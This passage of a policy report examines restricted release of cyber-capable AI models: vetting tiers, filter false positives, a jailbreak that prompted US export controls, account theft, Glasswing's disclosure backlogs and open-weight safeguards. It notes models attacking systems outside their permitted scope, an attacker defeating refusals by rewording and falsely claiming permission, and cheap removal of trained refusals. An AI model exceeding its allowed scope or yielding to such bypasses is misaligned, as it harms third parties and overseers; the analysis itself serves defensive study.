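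Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A company's own testing team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply professional certifications, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. It aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

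Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity filters for vetted users, so a penetration tester still faces the usual biology filters.

A model can do harm even when its user has been vetted. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can do harm through misalignment, meaning they pursue something other than what the user wants, as well as through misuse. Yu and colleagues saw a milder form of misalignment when models used by professional testers attacked systems outside the permitted area. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained that model to stay within the scope researchers set. It also urges customers to use a mode in which a separate check can block a risky action before the model carries it out.

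### How much legitimate work the filters block

Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four categories. "Prohibited use" covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that both attackers and professional testers do, including exploit development and moving between machines. The filters are supposed to block everything in both categories. They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but allow the rest. They are supposed to allow all "benign use", such as repairing known flaws or studying logs, so any block there is a mistake.

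Anthropic accepts these mistakes as a safety margin. It blocks any request that doesn't look clearly harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. When it expanded Project Glasswing, about a week before Fable's release, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release of such a model. The larger margin let Anthropic release Fable anyway by giving up some precision.

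Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose customers make 100,000 requests about security and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the others will stop 99 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the blocked requests are legitimate. Vetting helps because the developer can relax the filters for the professionals they block most often and keep the filters strict for everyone else.

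Anthropic's definition of a dangerous request also depends on what other models can do. The company tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Once many models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic thinks the benefit of letting defenders find and fix it outweighs the risk. AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the abilities of the best hosted ones four to seven months later. If that is right, the case for blocking an ability in a hosted model becomes much weaker after about that long.

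### The Amazon bypass and the June order

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That is a good result, but by the 3/n rule, testers of the same skill might still find one about every 330 hours, or a week's work for eight people. Breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, according to the model's documentation, quoted by SC Media.

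Within three days of the release, the US government learned of a narrower failure, in which Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department responded on 12 June by placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic needed an individual licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging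 technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department notify a single company that it needs a licence.

The second provision normally deals with the risk of goods reaching foreign military intelligence services. The order went far beyond those services, covering every foreign national, including allies' security teams and residents of the United States.

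In practice, the controls affected everyone, including Americans, because Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality and so suspended both models entirely (also reported in Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

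Anthropic argues that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. Weaker models it tested, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, foreign attackers could get elsewhere everything the order withheld from them, while defenders lost both models. Anthropic had a motive to play down the failure, but its claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

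The company then trained a new filter, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic already knew about this technique, so the figure doesn't measure how well the filter would block a new one. The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other factors. Amazon's technique would apparently score zero if Anthropic's account of it is right. That result suits Anthropic,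 but the rule is sensible because a restriction can't deny attackers what they can already get elsewhere.

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without issuing a licence order. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), on 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI had planned a general release and still expected one within weeks. A company can formally refuse such a request, but customers have no legal text to read or challenge.

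### Stolen accounts and late bans

Refusals and filters act on individual requests, and a determined attacker can keep asking, so it matters to combine them with account bans. If each attempt to get round a filter had a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. If each attempt also had a 10 per cent chance of getting the account banned, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent.

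An attacker with ten accounts can start again after each ban, which brings the chance back up to about 61 per cent. Bans are therefore effective only if getting another account is difficult, and stolen accounts make it easy. The French-speaking activist described earlier ran an entire campaign on other people's access keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. The extortionist who may have hit 17 organisations was active for a month. Monitoring helped to reconstruct what happened in these cases, but too late for many of the victims.

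The earlier evidence on refusals is also mixed. Refusals made the work harder for some participants in RAND's trial. OpenAI's safeguards seem to have kept the operator in Unit 42's report from using Codex for the attack, but the operator used a DeepSeek model instead.

No published case shows a criminal using Mythos, and the group that attacked AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. This evidence is encouraging, but most of it dates from when few organisations had access. A stolen account with Red Team Access would be far more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one, because the model would carry out the criminal's requests and the filters would not block them.

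The companies have tightened account security in response. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key since September. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will ban access keys in that tier. If the seven-day rule had applied to the key that ShinyHunters affiliates stole, they would have had to steal a replacement at least twice. But the rule covers only vetted accounts, and most of the thefts so far involved ordinary ones.

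Anthropic requires vetted customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without any data retention. These customers have presumably satisfied Anthropic in other ways, but if a thief or a dishonest employee used one of their accounts, Anthropic would have much less data to investigate.

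Someone using a sham testing firm to get Red Team Access needs a business registered for at least a year, public information about its services, two testers with certifications, and a report or client reference from the past 12 months. Most criminals would find it easier to download an open-weight model. An intelligence service could set up a real company with real testers and wait a year, so vetting probably does least against the most capable attackers, who also have the least need for a model's expertise.

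### The encryption block

On 8 December Anthropic added a rule that applies even to vetted users. It bans using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*, the rule took effect immediately and also forbids using Claude to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography depends. Filters enforce the rule on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including for members of the Cyber Verification Program.

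Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Those weaknesses prompted the US National Security Agency to issue a warning on 2 December urging organisations to move quickly to newer encryption. TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the block was a response to the pace of AI's progress in mathematics and cryptography.

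There is a reasonable case for treating encryption differently from software flaws. When a vetted tester finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can fix it and send out an update within weeks. If somebody breaks a standard encryption method, every product that uses it has to switch to another, which can take years. Anyone who has stored messages encrypted with it may also be able to read them, so one leak from an honest user could do lasting harm.

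But the filters also cover attacks on the newer cryptographic methods meant to replace today's. Cryptographers trust a method largely because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. If they cannot use the best models to attack these newer methods, they may recommend one with a weakness that a less restricted model later finds. Anthropic can still run such tests itself, but everyone else then has to rely on its results.

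Claude users can still add encryption to an application and look for mistakes in the code that implements it. Anthropic warns that the filters may wrongly block the design of new encryption and some number theory. It expects the filters to affect less than 0.006 per cent of Opus sessions. That rate is low for customers as a whole, but cryptographers probably account for a tiny share of all sessions and could still find a large part of their work blocked.

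### Who gets through the vetting

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the strongest models is practical but objects that it favors large companies, which can handle the paperwork and contracts that vetting involves. The volunteers who maintain the open-source software in those companies' products often cannot, and they will have to deal with the results when others run automated tools on their code.

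The published lists of early users partly support this. OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6-Cyber included Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic also restricts individuals more than organisations, allowing them to apply only for Defense Access. Many independent researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and persuade the software maker to fix it. To get permission for that work, they would have to form or join an organisation.

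The companies reply that most defenders do not need the highest tier. Anthropic names open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for, and its two-day review target is far shorter than a corporate review. Small testing firms can qualify for Red Team Access without an expensive company-level certificate. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for Daybreak Red as well as Blue. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

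These replies address the complaint about maintainers reasonably well, at least for Anthropic's models since October. A volunteer with a passport and a subscription can now use Mythos to check reported flaws. The replies are less convincing for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave first to selected customers. Neither credits nor grants give maintainers time to deal with what a model finds.

The complaint about countries is harder to answer because the companies openly take location into account. According to an earlier version of the rules for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considered an applicant's legal environment, the risk that it would pass the capability on, and the risk that someone could force it to give up access. The company was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm in a country whose government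 can demand its passwords may therefore be refused even if it has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic has a sound reason for this rule, since vetting a firm is pointless if its government can take over the account. But the US government has a role in approving the top tier, and in June it cut off every foreign user by letter. A foreign power company that relies on Specialized Access therefore has to trust the US government as well as Anthropic. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to publish how many applicants they accept and refuse in each country, and how many of those are small organisations, to show whether that is happening.

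## Results of restricted release: what defenders did with a head start

Anthropic began restricting its strongest models with Project Glasswing, which is still the main test of whether doing so gives defenders useful time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The policy institute IAPS calls this differential access in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

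### Members, money and conditions

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source software for flaws, and test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic expected members to share lessons with each other where they could and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

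Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to groups that help volunteers deal with the flaws the model finds, although members could also use their credits to write fixes.

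In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Specialized Access tier.

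### From a possible flaw to a fix

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. But Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 the members fixed.

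Anthropic has published much more about its own search of open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the first published numbers, and Anthropic (2026) updated its dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
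| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not published | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by most users | Unknown | Unknown |

The May review figures cover only flaws that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers agreed with that rating for 62 per cent of them. The number of flaws reported includes many that nobody had reviewed, because some maintainers had asked for everything the model found.

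Work piled up in three places, and the largest backlog was of possible flaws waiting for review. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 possible flaws as of 8 October, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Over the next 25 days, the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 9,000, while the number reviewed grew by only a few hundred.

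A second backlog formed after review. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report others.

The third backlog was the 4,458 reported flaws that maintainers had not fixed. Between May and November they fixed 532, a little over three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, although some are wrong or duplicates and need no fix. Faster human review, which Anthropic calls its bottleneck, would mostly have moved flaws into the maintainers' backlog.

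In May, Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because the reports were still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw. That period ended in August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes had been for those first 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent of them would still have had no recorded fix in November. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is also too optimistic for the whole list, because an average over patched flaws leaves out the slow ones. In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

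Outside counts of the fixes are lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably lags behind the total of 629, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Both totals may miss fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

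Companies that fix their own code have been much faster, probably in part because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic doesn't give the severity of these flaws or the number of customers.

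### The load on maintainers

Before Glasswing began, the volunteers had already noticed security reports improving. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, as saying that AI-written reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Good reports take more work than false ones, which can be dismissed, because somebody has to design, test and release a repair. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

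In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings to projects that sign up, without first having a person review them. This clears Anthropic's review backlog by leaving maintainers to check the findings. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with serious reports.

Checking these reports can take a lot of work. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck.

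That is much lower than Anthropic's figure of 94.2 per cent confirmed as real, but the two measure different things. Anthropic's figure comes from outside firms, which count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, and it covers only findings that people reviewed. Curl is also a single project that experts have searched for years, so a model may find fewer real flaws there than elsewhere. Still, maintainers who sign up for unreviewed reports should expect fewer than 94 per cent of them to be real.

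### What a head start is worth

A fix protects users only once they install it, and until then it can help attackers. A head start therefore helps defenders more if it lasts longer or if fixes reach users faster, but any fixes still not installed when it ends reduce its benefit.

Suppose the head start lasts T days, maintainers release r fixes a day, and users install each fix d days after its release. Fixes released in the first T − d days reach users in time. Those released in the last d days are public but not installed when attackers get a similar model. If w is the harm from one exposed flaw compared with the benefit of closing one in time, the value of the head start, counted in flaws, is

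r × (T − d) − w × r × d

From Anthropic's figures, r is about three a day. The end of the head start is harder to date. One choice is about 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began, when attackers could first download GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.AI had announced the model in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives Mythos Preview's score as 83.1 per cent. A stricter choice is 4 November, day 211, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

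The delay before installation varies even more. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. For Firefox, the median wait between a fix and its release was 19 days. With w set to 1, so that an exposed flaw does as much harm as a closed one does good, the results are:

| Length of head start | Delay | Closed in time | Exposed at the end | Value |
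|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 days | 90 days | 159 | 270 | −111 |
| 143 days | 19 days | 372 | 57 | 315 |
| 211 days | 90 days | 363 | 270 | 93 |
| 211 days | 19 days | 576 | 57 | 519 |

Faster fixing increases the size of these values but cannot change their sign, because r multiplies both parts. With w at 1, a head start is worth having only if it lasts more than twice as long as users take to install fixes. If users take 90 days, it must last more than about six months, which is within AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months. Getting users to install fixes sooner would therefore help more reliably than finding more flaws.

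The value of w is a guess. It should be below 1 if users update quickly, because an exposed flaw is dangerous only until they do, while a closed flaw stays closed. It should be above 1 if attackers would never have found most of the flaws without the fixes to guide them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This suggests that few exposed flaws have led to attacks so far, but w also depends on how many attacks the fixes prevented, which VulnCheck's count doesn't measure.

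The calculation also assumes that the rate of fixing is steady, that all flaws are equally serious, and that attackers can do little with a fix until the head start ends. Skilled attackers could use fixes before then, which would lower the value. The calculation also leaves out everything members fixed in their own products, which would raise the value. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one browser release equal more than two-fifths of the open-source total for seven months, and Firefox updates automatically. But the 576 closed flaws are only about 1.5 per cent of the possible flaws Anthropic has found in open-source code, so an attacker with a similar model would still have many to look for.

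Anthropic now behaves as though its lead in finding flaws is running out. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people are increasingly rediscovering the same flaws, so 90 days of secrecy protects users less than it did. Anthropic will allow more time for flaws that cannot be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

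The shorter deadline may speed up some fixes, but where maintainers are already years behind, Anthropic could end up publishing flaws that have no fix. It will also publish serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, after giving maintainers 30 more days. Whether this helps users depends on how many attackers have already found the same flaws, and Anthropic has not published how often others rediscover the flaws it finds.

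### Whether early access was worth it

Anthropic argued for Glasswing on the grounds that similar models would soon reach people who would misuse them, so defenders should start first. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed at the time that it was reasonable to keep everyone else out to give trusted teams extra months. He also checked one of Anthropic's examples, the old OpenBSD flaw, and found a matching fix dated 25 March, before the announcement.

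In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts, the first open-weight one arrived in less than three months. Defenders had fixed some important flaws by then, most clearly in Firefox, so the claim that early access let them act first is true for those flaws. The claim is much weaker for open-source software, where most reported flaws were still unfixed in November. In October Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

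In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, 26 June 2026), Uren argues that restricting such models is futile. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often using vague, unskilled prompts. Uren thinks that by June the same person could have done this with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine. The hosted models' safeguards had hardly slowed him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got the flagged requests through by rewording them and insisting that he had permission. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies.

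He is right that a criminal did not need Mythos for this kind of work. But his article came out too early to show that restricting Mythos was pointless. The best open-weight model that month, GLM-5.2, was still far behind the best hosted models at writing exploits, and even a temporary lead can be useful. By November his argument was much stronger for Mythos, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic had better models to restrict. The value of restricting each new generation therefore depends on whether defenders can install their fixes in the months before open-weight models catch up.

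Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start on improving security, so governments need not choose between restriction and better security. The blogger jyn, writing in September after Z.AI released a smaller version of GLM-5.3, supports limiting the strongest models to approved users but argues that deploying fixes is now the hard part. Some critical systems can be updated only by someone on site or in carefully planned stages, and fixing Linux does not protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012. Anthropic's figures support jyn's argument only indirectly, because nobody has measured how many users installed the fixes.

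Another objection is that defenders did not need Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own system beat Mythos in several tests. Schneier says in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws.

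The evidence supports the modest version of this objection. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and customers patched more than 2,000 with Opus 4.7 in three weeks. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent, about four-fifths of Mythos Preview's score. VulnCheck counts 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by early November, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. It traces only 442 of them to Anthropic. Members may have fixed others without crediting the model, but most of the increase evidently came from other sources.

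Schneier's stronger claim fits the evidence less well. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. In Anthropic's own tests, the two models differed even more in writing exploits. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks people to trust numbers without releasing the details is better supported.

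If public models could already find many of the flaws, defenders gained less from early access than the totals suggest. But the restriction also seems to have kept attackers from using a model that is much better at writing exploits, which is a benefit even if defenders found nothing with it. Defenders also face obstacles with public models, since Anthropic's block most security work for customers it has not vetted, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

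### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could use Anthropic's ledger to test how much Mythos Preview added. For each finding, the ledger holds a hash, a short code that lets others check later that Anthropic has not changed the details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, researchers could take a random sample of the flaws and give the public models of April 2026 the same code as it stood then, with the same token budget that Mythos Preview had. The share of flaws these models found would show how much of the work needed a restricted model. The models could not have memorised the answers, because they were trained before Anthropic published the details. The sample would have to include unfixed flaws, since the fixed ones may be easier to find.

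Testing whether early access made users safer would be harder. An AI developer could randomly divide several hundred open-source projects into two groups, scan one with a restricted model and the other with the best public model, and give maintainers in both groups the same help. Once an open-weight model matched the restricted model, researchers would run it on the versions people had installed and count the flaws it could exploit. Fixes that users had not installed would therefore not count as a benefit.

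Even that experiment would not measure the benefit of keeping the model from attackers. That would require a comparison with a similar model on general release. GPT-5.5 is the nearest example, because OpenAI offered it to ordinary customers in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 had filters, and nobody publishes attack data broken down by the model used. Several developers would have to share such data for the months before and after each release. Even then, with so few releases to compare, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

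## Controls on published weights and on the computers that run them

Restricting a hosted model stops helping once somebody publishes weights that can do the same work. Before publishing a model's weights, its developer can reduce the danger by changing what the model can do or by delaying the release. After publication, the remaining controls are on the computers that run the model, few of which the developer owns.

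### Retraining a model for harm before release

When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it knew that users could retrain them. Testing the models only as released would therefore have shown little about what an attacker could do with them. So OpenAI first retrained the models itself to make them as dangerous as possible in cybersecurity and biology, a method that its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained them on capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where they could write and run code. For biology, it gave them web access and trained them on tasks related to creating biological threats.

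Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its High level of danger in both fields. It also did not go far beyond the open-weight models already available, although it might have been slightly more capable in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. But it shows only the least an attacker could achieve, because somebody else may retrain the model more skilfully or build a better harness. The harness alone made a large difference to GPT-5's results in the test on a university network. Published weights stay available as harnesses improve, so gpt-oss could become more useful to attackers even if the model itself doesn't change.

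Comparing a new model with those already published can also miss a large increase in ability made through small steps. If each release is 5 per cent more capable than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully report a small step, but 15 such steps double the ability. Such a comparison would have flagged GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench.

### Leaving out dangerous training data

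A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by removing the relevant texts from its training data. This has worked fairly well in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects, and 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens largely failed to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

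Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive skill in this way. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction on 24 October, 11 days before it published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of exploit building, compared with 90.5 per cent for the comparison model.

The difference measures the effect of removing data only if the two models were otherwise alike. Even then, the effect is small. If the scores are the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker needs about 12 per cent more attempts per exploit on average at 0.81 than at 0.905. If they are the share of flaws that the model can exploit at all, the attacker loses about one flaw in ten and can try another instead.

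AISI's tests in December were no more encouraging. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or bypass any safeguard. Removing data does not address this compliance. The model also performed comparably to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but those tests covered whole intrusions and did not measure exploit development separately. Moonshot's own figures are therefore a more direct measure of the skill it tried to reduce.

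Removing data will probably work less well for exploits than for biological weapons. Making a biological weapon depends on particular facts and procedures that relatively few texts contain, while making an exploit depends mostly on understanding code. To fix a crash, a programmer has to find the input that causes it, work out what the program does to its memory and reproduce the fault on demand. An exploit writer starts the same way. A developer could delete every exploit tutorial from a model's training data, but deleting the material on memory and debugging would make the model a worse programmer. A model that keeps those skills can look up much of the rest, as the agents that attacked Taiwan's government did when they needed a new method.

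Practice can also restore the ability, because a model that already programs well can improve by trial and error without any texts about exploits. OpenAI gave gpt-oss this kind of practice, and an attacker with enough computing power could do the same with any published weights.

Z.AI writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that cyber ability developed faster than it expected as it trained GLM-5.2 further. The company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, so the gain was not purely a by-product of learning to program. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI had not intended the model to become so much better at exploiting those flaws.

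### Safeguards that resist retraining

Trained refusals remain in published weights, but they are cheap to remove. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, close to what Epoch AI spent on computing for one Firefox exploit. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can then share the altered model.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues presented a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. They applied it to knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that the protection often failed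 under small changes to the test conditions.

The developer is at a disadvantage because it publishes one set of weights, which has to withstand every later attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. An attacker can keep trying on a private computer, using methods that nobody had thought of when the model came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) accepts that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

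Protection against retraining could be worth having even if it is imperfect. If retraining cost $1 million instead of $1,200, few criminals would pay for it. An intelligence service could afford it, but it already has people who write exploits. The main risk would be that somebody with money retrained the model and then leaked or sold the result.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Baptista and Chen of Reuters write that Z.AI used language that echoed Project Glasswing and planned to admit more partners later. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety to justify delaying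 the release of weights.

Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Firefox fixes typically waited 19 days for a release, so even if a partner had found a flaw and Mozilla had fixed it on the first day, most users would probably still have been exposed when the weights came out. The delay could be more useful for testing the model and warning defenders.

Z.AI also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals carry over to a downloaded copy. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release.

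In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in that comparison, and its hosted models presumably had filters that a downloaded model lacks. The failure rates matter even without the comparison, because better refusals would at least have forced attackers to pay for retraining or find an altered copy, which would probably have put off some amateurs.

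The study also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview produced 56 in 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

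One Anthropic researcher also ran GLM-5.3 for a day on a copy of a popular browser, giving the work less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Because an expert directed the model, this is better evidence about how little time an expert needs to spend than about what a beginner could do.

### What the owners of computers could check

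Even when the weights are public, an attacker still needs a computer that can run them. Some companies that supply the files or the computing power could check their customers, but some see much more of what a customer does than others.

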